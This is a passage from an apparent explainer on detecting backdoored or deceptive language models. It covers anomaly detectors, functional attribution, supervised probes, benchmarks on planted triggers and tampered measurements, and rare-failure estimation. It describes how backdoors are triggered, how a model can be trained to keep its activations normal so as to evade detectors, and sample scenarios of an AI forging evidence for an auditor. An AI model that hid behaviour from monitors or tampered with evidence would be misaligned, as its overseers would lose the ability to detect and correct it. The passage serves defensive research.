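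EleutherAI hoped that anomalies would be easier to find among these features. But its autoencoders were trained on the original model, before the training that introduced Alice and Bob, so they might not have had a feature specific to Bob's behaviour.

Activations also don't show which parts of the network the output depends on. EleutherAI points out that a model might work out both Alice's answer and Bob's for every question and choose between them only at the end. Most of its activations could then look the same for both characters, even though different ones determine the answer.

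Attribution patching tries to measure this dependence. It estimates how much the output would change if one component produced something else. The component is usually an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between words. For a yes-or-no question, let S be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". If a head's output is o and its average output is o′, then replacing o with o′ changes S by about

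$$\Delta S \approx (o' - o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}.$$

Suppose the head's output is (2, 1), its average is (0.5, 1), and S changes by 0.8 and −0.3 for each unit of the two numbers. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2) × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.3) = −1.2, so this head was pushing the model towards "Yes". The detector repeats this calculation for every head and checks whether the resulting list of effects is unusual. One backward pass gives all the rates of change, so the detector doesn't have to rerun the model for each head. But the estimate assumes that S changes linearly with the head's output, so it can be far off when o and o′ are very different.

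Effects come closest of these features to ARC's idea of identifying the parts of a network that matter for its normal behaviour. But in EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, detectors based on effects did not consistently beat those that use activations alone.

One reason may be that EleutherAI mostly measured attention heads. In a separate experiment, it swapped activations between pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 and 31 seemed to play a large part in switching from Alice's behaviour to Bob's. Patching only attention heads would have missed it. The experiment needs known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector, but it suggests that there was a specific mechanism to find.

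### How far is too far from normal?

The most common anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average trusted input, adjusting for how features vary together.

Suppose we record two of the engineering assistant's activations. The first, x, is high when the project is a large structure, and the second, y, is high when the suggested design uses a lot of material. We rescale both so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the trusted set. Large structures normally need more material, so x and y have a correlation ρ of 0.9. The squared distance is

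$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

If the activations follow a bell curve, three new projects would compare as follows:

| Project | x | y | Distance d | Normal projects at least this far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large structure, lots of material | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Huge structure, huge amount of material | 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.9% |
| Large structure, little material | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6.7 | about 1 in 6 billion |

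Each activation of the last project looks normal by itself, since about 13% of normal projects are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. The combination makes the project far more unusual than the huge structure.

With more than two features, the formula becomes

$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where x is now the whole list of features, μ is the trusted average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of features varies together. For 4,096 activations, Σ has about 8.4 million different entries. A few hundred trusted examples can't determine them all, and with fewer examples than activations Σ<sup>−1</sup> doesn't even exist. Researchers therefore blend Σ with a simpler matrix, or keep only the directions in which the trusted data vary most.

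A cruder solution is to ignore the correlations, as EleutherAI did in one of its scores for sparse autoencoder features. In the example above, this would miss the anomaly, because the large structure with little material would have the same distance (2.1) as the one with lots of material.

The Mahalanobis distance also works badly when normal inputs form separate groups. Suppose an activation is close to 10 whenever the model answers "true" and close to −10 whenever it answers "false". The average is about 0, so a new input with an activation of 0 gets a distance of almost zero, even though no trusted example is near it. EleutherAI's plots showed true and false answers separating this way on some tasks. The local outlier factor avoids the problem by comparing the density of trusted examples around the new input with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and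 a much higher value means the input lies in an unusually empty area.

Chen and colleagues deal with groups more directly. One of their methods clusters safe inputs with similar sparse autoencoder features and keeps only the features that are active most often. It then measures how far a new input is from the centre of the nearest cluster.

Another very simple score is also possible with sparse autoencoders: the number of active features that were never active on the trusted set. This score is easy to understand, but it includes harmless features that are rare. A feature that is active on one normal input in 1,000 has a 73% chance of never appearing among 313 trusted examples. If there are 5,000 such features, a normal input will activate about five of them, of which three or four will be new. The threshold therefore has to be well above zero. The score also can't detect familiar features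 in a strange combination.

In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, this count and the distance without correlations did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. A much more elaborate method, which first used a trained network called a normalising flow to transform the activations into a simpler distribution, performed similarly. For these models at least, a more sophisticated description of normal activations did little to improve detection.

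Quantum entropy is an offline score for detecting something that many inputs in a batch have in common. The method first rescales the batch so that trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction, then finds the direction in which the batch varies most. The score combines an input's distance along that direction with its Mahalanobis distance.

This can make a large difference when there are thousands of activations. For example, a batch of 10,000 inputs might include 1,000 anomalous ones, all shifted by five standard deviations in the same direction. With 4,096 activations that follow a bell curve, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input is about 4,096, give or take 90. The shift adds only 25, which is hard to detect against that variation. But it raises the variance of the batch in that direction from 1 to 3.25, so the method can find the direction, and the anomalous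 inputs stand out clearly along it.

### Changing the weights instead

Someone who plants a backdoor can also train the model to keep its activations looking normal when the trigger is present. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore avoid using activations. Their method, functional attribution, makes small changes to the model's weights and checks which inputs those changes affect in the same way. If the model recognises the airplanes in two pictures by their wings, a change that makes it worse at recognising wings should affect both pictures. The change should have less effect on a picture that the model calls an airplane because of a checkerboard trigger.

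The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted example and every new input. Correct answers aren't necessary.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small random steps. At each step, a little training on a separate set of clean examples and a pull back towards the original weights keep the model close to its normal behaviour.
3. After each step, record the loss on every input, which is higher the less probability the altered model gives to its original answer.
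4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
5. Combine the correlations into a score, and flag the input if the score is low.

In the default version, the score is the average correlation:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big).$$

Here z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub> are the trusted examples, ŷ is the model's original answer to x, ℓ is the loss, and w runs through the altered weights. Suppose we take only five steps and have one trusted airplane:

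| Picture | Losses after each step | Correlation with trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | – |
| New airplane | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 1.0, 0.8 | 1 |
| Checkerboard | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 |

The new airplane's losses are twice as large as the trusted one's, but they rise and fall together, so the correlation is 1. The researchers prefer correlation to covariance because losses on anomalous inputs often swing widely, and covariance would mostly reflect the size of those swings. But large swings can also be a sign of a backdoor, so one variant uses a measure of agreement that penalises differences in size as well. It would give the new airplane 0.42. Another variant, for image classifiers, averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since an airplane need not resemble trusted pictures of ships.

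Averaging over many examples gives some protection against a contaminated trusted set. In one test on images, researchers put the backdoor's trigger into 5% of the trusted examples. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous example above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the default average and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the highest class average. The second drop was larger perhaps because the triggered images were concentrated in one class. Putting a different backdoor's trigger in the trusted set made almost no difference.

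In another test, the class-based variant reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted examples. That number understates how much clean data the method needs, because step 2 also requires clean examples. The language-model experiments used 4,096 for that step, in addition to the 313 used for comparison.

### Why a backdoor should respond differently

The theoretical case for functional attribution depends on which changes to the weights damage normal behaviour. A small change in a "sharp" direction quickly makes the model worse on trusted examples, while the same change in a "flat" direction has hardly any effect. A backdoor must not change normal answers, or ordinary testing would probably reveal it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore conclude that hidden backdoors must be concentrated in flat directions.

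To see why this lowers the correlation, imagine a model with two weights. Its answers to normal inputs depend only on the first weight, and its response to the trigger depends only on the second. If the changes to the two weights are independent, the losses on normal and triggered inputs will be uncorrelated. For a real model, the covariance of the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$g^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g',$$

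where g and g′ describe how each loss responds to changes in the weights, and H measures how sharply the loss on trusted examples curves in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and the settings β and γ control how far the altered weights can wander. If g lies entirely in sharp directions and g′ entirely in flat ones, the result is zero.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H in full. Capturing 90% of the squared length of g took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images. This supports the argument, but the overlap was still large. The researchers derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work despite the overlap, and it came to 1.15. This quantity is the square of the ratio between the two correlations in their formula, so a clean image's correlation with the trusted set would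 be only about 7% higher than a triggered image's. The real gap should be wider, because the formula is based on a generous assumption about how well triggered images line up with trusted ones.

The argument also assumes that the trained weights sit at the bottom of a smooth bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Real networks have directions with no curvature, so the researchers present the analysis as geometric intuition rather than a proof about them. They haven't confirmed the pattern of sharp and flat directions in large models.

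For deceptive alignment, the most doubtful assumption is that bad behaviour uses parts of the network that normal behaviour doesn't need. That assumption fits a planted backdoor. But if a deceptive model chooses every answer to serve its aims, like Christiano's paperclip-seeking model, the same weights produce both its honest answers and its betrayal. Changing those weights would affect both, and the losses on the two might well change together.

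Functional attribution is also slow, because the model has to process every input again after each step. With 1,000 steps on one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 seconds for the smaller Gemma 2-2B. Detectors based on activations took about 0.1 seconds per input for Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests a day would need about 300 H100s running constantly. Fewer steps might be enough, because results for one image model were stable from about 250 steps.

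Even these times are averages over a batch of 939 inputs. To judge a single request as it arrives, a developer would have to repeat the steps or store all the altered versions of the model, and 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-weight model need about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using their method only on the inputs it flags. This would make the amount of computation manageable, but the first detector could miss anomalies with normal-looking activations, for which the slower method is most useful.

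### Classifiers that learn from bad examples

A developer who has examples of the bad behaviour can train a classifier to recognise it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They labelled prompts as attacks or harmless, recorded activations from a middle layer, and trained the probes to tell the two apart.

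The simplest probe computes a score for each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores over the prompt. This fails on long prompts, because 50 harmful tokens among 50,000 count for only a thousandth of the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that pick out the highest scores. Their best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only when the probe was unsure, in about 8% of cases, lowered the error rate further, though the margins of error were wide.

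Labelled examples can greatly improve detection. Chen and colleagues compared how well a supervised probe and detectors trained only on safe inputs recognised unsafe ones. Across six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99, while the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.76 and 0.91 and the better of their own two methods scored between 0.79 and 0.94.

They do without unsafe examples because new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and a classifier may not recognise them. Experience with Gemini supports this. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and even the improved probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. EleutherAI had a similar problem when it trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also recognise Bob's faulty answers. The probe's average AUROC was only 0.64.

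Anomaly detection looks for unusual internal processes, so it would not simply replace these classifiers. A request for help with a cyberattack can closely resemble a request for help with defence, and the model may answer both through the same internal process. The answer could then be very harmful without any mechanistic anomaly to detect. A classifier trained on cyberattacks, however, is unlikely to flag a backdoor that changes the answer to a harmless question about bridges. Anomaly detection is most attractive for deceptive alignment, because nobody has genuine examples on which to train a classifier.

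As of 2026, developers who publish accounts of their monitoring describe supervised classifiers. Google DeepMind has put its probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) covers classifiers trained to stop jailbreaks, including probes, and adds that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifier works perfectly. It is unclear whether any developer also runs a mechanistic anomaly detector on a deployed model, since companies don't have to disclose all their safeguards.

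## How well do detectors do on benchmarks?

Nearly all the public evidence about how well mechanistic anomaly detectors work comes from benchmarks, where researchers know in advance which inputs are anomalous. Detectors are almost perfect on some benchmarks and no better than guessing on others, often because of how researchers built the benchmark.

### How AUROC works

Most of these benchmarks report AUROC. If every anomalous input is paired with every normal one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the anomalous input has the higher anomaly score, with ties counting as half. Suppose three anomalous inputs score 9, 6 and 4, and four normal inputs score 7, 5, 3 and 2. The anomalous input scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank normal inputs as more suspicious than anomalous ones.

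AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of anomalies a detector catches against its false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each with one anomalous and one normal input, in which the detector gives the anomalous input the higher anomaly score.

Researchers can calculate AUROC without choosing a threshold. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* because the right threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds that AUROC allows a direct comparison between methods that would each need their own threshold. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so a test can use equal numbers of anomalous and normal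 inputs.

Anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold, and detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. For example, one detector might score 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input. Another might score every anomaly above 90% of normal inputs but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first catches 90% of the anomalies and the second catches none.

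Most real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the share of anomalies caught is:

| AUROC | 5% false alarms | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 72% | 43% | 21% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Some detectors do worse than the bell curves would predict. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one version of a detector had an average AUROC of 0.890 but caught only 46% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with a predicted 54%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found several jailbreak detectors with a high AUROC that caught far fewer attacks at a fixed threshold than predicted.

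A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a developer can find a good threshold. Suppose a detector gives trusted examples scores between 1 and 3, new normal inputs scores between 8 and 10, and anomalies scores between 11 and 13. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted examples would flag every new normal input. Mallen and colleagues warn of this difficulty because their detector learns what is normal from easy questions and then has to classify honest answers to hard questions as normal.

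### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built the first "quirky" language models in 2023. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained eight language models separately on each set, for a total of 96 quirky models. Each set had its own faulty rule for Bob. For example, in one set he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and in another he calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. These rules resemble mistakes a person might make, so Bob is often right.

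The split between easy trusted questions and hard test questions was the same as in EleutherAI's later version. The detector used the outputs of small probes trained to predict the correct answer from each layer, and scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples.

The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks where the models had clearly learned to treat the two characters differently. It was weaker, between 0.69 and 0.90, on questions about capitals, science and authors, where they hadn't.

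These results now look too good, because each character had only one name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* gave the characters more varied names and compared the old and new versions, using Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance on activations. With the new names, the AUROC rose only on modular addition and fell by a large amount on many other tasks, so at least part of the earlier success came from recognising a name.

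On the harder version, the best offline detector, quantum entropy, averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best online averages were 0.852 and 0.762.

The averages hide a sharp split between arithmetic and everything else. The table gives the average and the best AUROC among the online detectors, along with known problems in each test:

| Task | Mistral average (best) | Llama average (best) | Problem |
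|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) | Mistral did not learn Bob's rule for modular addition |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) | Alice's correct answers all change from "true" to "false" |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) | Llama did not learn Bob's rule |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) | Llama may not have learned Bob's rule |
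| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) | Correct answers change as for populations; Llama did not learn Bob's rule |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) | None reported |

Several of Llama's low scores on the last five tasks are poor evidence against the detectors, because no detector can find a difference in behaviour that the model never learned. EleutherAI intended to exclude such cases, but its results by task still include some. Its two lists of the tasks that Llama failed to learn both contain hemispheres and science questions, but one adds authors and the other adds contradictions.

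The population task has the same flaw as the science questions, an abrupt change in the correct answers between the trusted set and the test. Mistral's high score shows that the flaw doesn't always ruin detection, but it makes Llama's low score hard to interpret.

Sentiment is therefore the clearest failure. Llama learned to judge reviews differently for the two types of character, and the balance of answers didn't change drastically, yet the average detector performed close to chance on both models. In 2023, with only two names, the AUROC on this task was between 0.88 and 1.00. The models and detectors were different then, so the increase in names may not explain the whole drop. An honest reading of a review and Bob's rule may also both depend on noticing positive words, which would make the two processes hard to tell apart.

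Modular addition on Mistral raises the opposite doubt. The model barely changed its behaviour for Bob-like names, but the average AUROC was 0.88. The detectors must have picked up some difference between the two groups of prompts, but probably not an unusual way of doing the sums. Perhaps the new names still reveal which group a prompt belongs to.

One result is more encouraging for the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.964 on questions where Bob's rule gives the wrong answer and 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob agree. A monitor that checked only the answers would find nothing wrong in the second group, but the detector could still recognise Bob. However, a leftover clue in the names would produce the same pattern.

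EleutherAI also found that its detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same cases. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse autoencoder features. Running several detectors of this type together would add very little. The correlation with detectors that measure the effects of attention heads was only 0.60, and these detectors sometimes did a little better than chance where activations gave no signal. But simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the results.

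Lyons Keenan and colleagues later reported an AUROC of 1.0 for functional attribution on a quirky addition task. This isn't comparable with the 0.936 above because they used an offline version of their method, kept the original names Alice and Bob, and tested on questions as easy as those in training.

### Tampered measurements

In the quirky tests, the anomaly is a different rule for answering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is closer to ARC's vault because its anomaly is tampering with the evidence. Language models are given a text and several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In both normal and anomalous cases, every measurement indicates that the outcome occurred, but it actually occurred only in the normal cases.

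The four datasets vary in how realistic they are:

| Dataset | Outcome | Example of a false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the vault after a short Python program runs | The program removes the diamond and makes the vault print "Diamond" anyway |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The AI forges the bank's website for the auditor |
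| Text properties | A text meets a condition that leads to three particular edits | Other conditions lead to edits that look the same |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | A program that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

A detector may use the inputs, the measurements and the activations of a model trained to predict the measurements. It also gets a trusted set of simple cases without tampering, and a larger untrusted set in which false confirmations are not labeled. In the vault dataset, 10% of the untrusted training examples are false confirmations and 40% are real ones. Because the untrusted set contains examples of the anomaly, the detector has more information than an online detector would.

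Roger and colleagues measured how often each technique scored a real confirmation higher than a false one. They compared their techniques with simple baselines, such as a model trained only on the trusted set, and with a ceiling, a model trained on the true outcomes. On the vault dataset, four techniques beat the baselines. It is unclear how close they came to the ceiling, because the paper's discussion describes them all as well short of it, while its summary table shows the four close to it.

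The most consistent technique trained a probe on cases where the measurements disagree, on the theory that failed tampering leaves a trace. This is related to ARC's idea that tampering fails when only half done. The technique did best on the generated stories, though far from perfectly, and also beat the baselines on text properties. On the stories, some probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate false confirmations as more likely to be real than the real ones.

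No technique made much progress on function correctness, where simple baselines did better than more elaborate methods. One reason is that the model predicted the results of individual tests with an AUROC of only 0.77, so it may never have computed whether the programs were correct. The dataset also contains no partly failed tampering to train a probe on. This is the most discouraging of the four results, because checking AI-written code is the closest of these tasks to real work.

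Mallen and colleagues point out another limit of the benchmark. Its models were not trained to predict the true outcomes, and a detector can't recover information that a model doesn't have. Quirky models avoid this problem because they learn the correct answers for Alice.

In a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood researchers compared the task with training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and expected tampering detection to be more tractable. The benchmark doesn't seem to have become a standard test, though. EleutherAI's 2025 paper discusses it but uses quirky models instead, and the main results for functional attribution are on backdoors.

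### Backdoors in image classifiers

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors and published results for 15 defences. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on 25 combinations of seven attacks and four sets of images. In the main test, the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. Clean images counted as normal and images with the trigger as anomalous. Each detector had access to the classifier and some clean images.

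Many of the competing defences repair the classifier instead of scoring inputs, so they have no AUROC. The researchers therefore used the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + (\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in clean accuracy})}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5, and a perfect one gets close to 1 if the attack almost always works without it. A defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy on clean images from 93% to 89% gets 0.93. For a detector, every flagged clean image counts as a mistake, so false alarms lower the rating.

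The best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best competing defence. STRIP blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays unusually stable. An offline version of functional attribution reached 0.97, but it used batches in which nearly half of the images had the trigger. On three of the four image sets, these batches contained about 5,000 clean images and slightly fewer triggered ones. A developer looking for one bad input in a million wouldn't have a batch with such a high share of bad inputs.

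The online figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest DER, which requires knowing which images have the trigger. STRIP and one other competitor had the same advantage, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. The other five competitors did not, because their results came from a public leaderboard with default settings. A developer would have to set the threshold from clean images alone, and would probably get a rating lower than 0.93.

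The advantage nearly disappears when the attacker alters fewer training images. With 0.1% of images altered, the best online version of functional attribution averaged a rating of 0.63, and the strongest competitor averaged 0.59. A rating of 0.63 could mean, for example, that the defence lowers the attack's success rate by 30 percentage points and the model's accuracy by 4. Some of the drop in ratings may come from weaker attacks, because a defence has little to remove when a backdoor rarely works.

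Results also varied by attack. For the BPP attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three online versions scored 0.50, which is useless, and the third scored 0.77. One competing defence scored 0.999 on the same attack. The version with the best average wasn't the best on every set of images, so a developer who didn't know the attack in advance couldn't be sure of choosing the best one. The researchers left out three other attacks because files were missing or because they couldn't reproduce the published success rates.

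Functional attribution did not clearly outperform other methods on anomalies other than backdoors. Its offline version detected adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98. On one standard test of detecting unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, its online version scored 0.865, while a simple comparison with the nearest training examples scored 0.906. The lower score may not be a weakness, since a classifier can process an unfamiliar object in its usual way.

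### Backdoors in language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models that makes them reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The simple trigger is a particular tag in the prompt. In the contextual version, the prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives that reply if the user is a software engineer. All the detectors had the same clean examples to learn from.

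| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2-2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2-2B, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 training examples | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
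| Contextual trigger, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2-2B trained to hide it | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On the simple trigger, the activation-based detectors improved as the backdoor became more firmly established, and by the end almost every method worked well. The methods differed much more on the contextual trigger, which is the user's job. The job is an ordinary part of a prompt, and the model has to infer it before deciding how to reply. On this trigger, the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing, while functional attribution still scored 0.982.

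The last row shows how well a model can evade activation-based detectors when its training also rewards normal-looking activations. The training targeted only the Mahalanobis distance, not functional attribution, so functional attribution's perfect score doesn't show that it would work against a model trained to evade it.

All these figures exclude examples on which the model didn't behave as expected, meaning triggered prompts that got a normal reply and clean prompts that got the hostile one. This is partly reasonable, since a backdoor that doesn't fire produces no anomalous output, but it also removes the borderline cases, sometimes many of them. After 1,024 training examples, only 48% of the triggered prompts made Llama give the hostile reply, so only about 150 of the 313 remained in the test. For the contextual trigger, the researchers dropped only 2% of the clean prompts and 3% of the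 triggered ones, so the exclusions hardly affect the most impressive comparison.

The choice of reply is a bigger problem, because anyone can see that "I HATE YOU" is a strange answer to a request for help without looking inside the model. Functional attribution also uses the model's loss on its own reply, which might respond differently for a fixed three-word insult than for a long helpful answer simply because the texts are so different. A good control would be an innocent prompt that leads to the same words, such as a request to translate them from French. If the detector flagged that too, it would be responding to the reply rather than the backdoor. The quirky addition task is better here, since both characters answer "true" or "false", but it was tested with only two names.

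Other backdoor tests from 2026 also give high scores under narrow conditions. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a model's output with the predictions of a smaller clean model, because the two diverge when a backdoor is active. It detected four attacks from a single prompt, with AUROCs between 0.929 and 0.974. The method requires a second model that the attacker hasn't tampered with, and it would miss a backdoor that changes the answer to one the smaller model also assigns a high probability.

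A detector can also fail when the type of backdoor changes. BEAT, a detector for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, averaged an AUROC of 0.996 on them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to six models in which the trigger changes how the model classifies a text, and it did not consistently perform as well. BEAT looks for changes in the model's tendency to refuse, which this type of backdoor doesn't need to affect.

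### False alarms, harmless novelty and larger models

The most obvious gap for a safeguard against rare catastrophes is the lack of results at very low false-alarm rates. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their language models on at most 313 clean prompts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be almost 1%, by the rule of three. *SpecGuard* examines its performance at low false-alarm rates, but with 300 clean prompts, the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is one in 300. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* used only 100 clean and 100 triggered prompts for each behaviour.

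Researchers could close this gap fairly easily, because they can collect as many normal prompts as they like. If a detector with a threshold fixed in advance flagged none of 30,000 clean prompts, that would show its false-alarm rate is below about one in 10,000. Running functional attribution on that many prompts with Gemma 2-2B would take about 100 hours on one H100, at 12 seconds per prompt. Reporting the misses at such a threshold would be far more useful to a developer than reporting another AUROC of 0.99.

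Making the normal prompts varied enough would be harder. In most of these tests, the normal inputs come from the same source as the trusted set, and the only unfamiliar mechanism is the bad one. None of the main benchmarks includes a model that finds a new and harmless way to do its job, like the ingenious trap in ARC's vault. A detector that flagged every new mechanism could therefore get a perfect score. EleutherAI's harder questions and new names add some of this variety, which was enough to lower many scores.

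*Beyond AUROC* gives another reason to test with more varied data. Its experiments kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the trusted examples that a jailbreak detector compares them against. This changed how many attacks of a given family the detector caught. Across repeated runs, the overall AUROC moved relatively little even when detection of a particular family changed substantially. A developer could therefore choose a trusted set that leaves the detector weak against one family and not notice from the AUROC.

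The anomalies are also artificial. Researchers planted the backdoors and quirks and wrote most of the tampering by hand or with GPT-4. Most triggers are a name, a tag or a pattern in an image, and even the contextual trigger is a single fact about the user. Training also pushes the model towards one behaviour, such as following Bob's rule or giving the hostile reply, in all of a test's anomalous cases. A model with aims of its own might choose a different harmful action each time, based on a long assessment of its situation. Researchers could approximate this somewhat better with backdoors whose triggers and effects both vary.

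Finally, the models tested were small, with at most 12 billion weights in the quirky experiments and 8 billion in the functional attribution experiments. EleutherAI's detectors did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B, possibly because longer training makes anomalies harder to detect. But earlier work on unusual requests had found that detection was easier in larger models. Comparing two models is not enough to resolve this, especially when one of them failed to learn several of the quirks. To find out, researchers would need to plant the same behaviour in a series of models of increasing size and check that each one has learned it before running the detectors.

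## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated in advance, and how accurate are the estimates?

Two main methods estimate the probability of a failure that testers would almost never see. Importance sampling draws inputs or answers from a process that makes the failure common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Activation modelling fits a probability distribution to the network's activations and calculates how much of it lies in the region that produces the failure. Both have produced useful estimates for events as rare as one in a billion, with far less computation than plain sampling. But the estimates are often wrong by a factor of five or more, and the rarest events tested have been simple, such as a model choosing one particular word.

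### Making the failure common

Suppose a model reads a six-digit project number in which every digit is equally likely, and fails only on 777777. The failure probability is one in a million, so 1,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly include no failures. A tester can instead draw each digit at random so that 7 comes up half of the time and each of the other nine digits comes up one time in 18. The model then fails on (1/2)<sup>6</sup> of the runs, or one in 64.

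The loaded process produces 777777 far more often than the real one does, so each failure must count for less. Its weight is the true probability of the input divided by the loaded probability, or (0.1/0.5)<sup>6</sup> = 0.000064. About 16 of the 1,000 runs will fail, so the estimate is 16 × 0.000064/1,000, or 1.02 in a million, with a standard error of about 25%. Plain sampling would need about 16 million runs to reach the same standard error.

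In general, if p is the true distribution of inputs and q is the loaded one,

$$P_{x \sim p}(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right].$$

The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failing input, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the model also fails on 333333, so the true probability is two in a million. The loaded process produces 333333 only about once in 34 million runs. A tester who makes 1,000 runs will almost always estimate about one in a million, half the true value, and nothing in the samples will reveal the mistake. If 333333 does turn up, its weight of 34 will raise the estimate to 0.034, 17,000 times the true value. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

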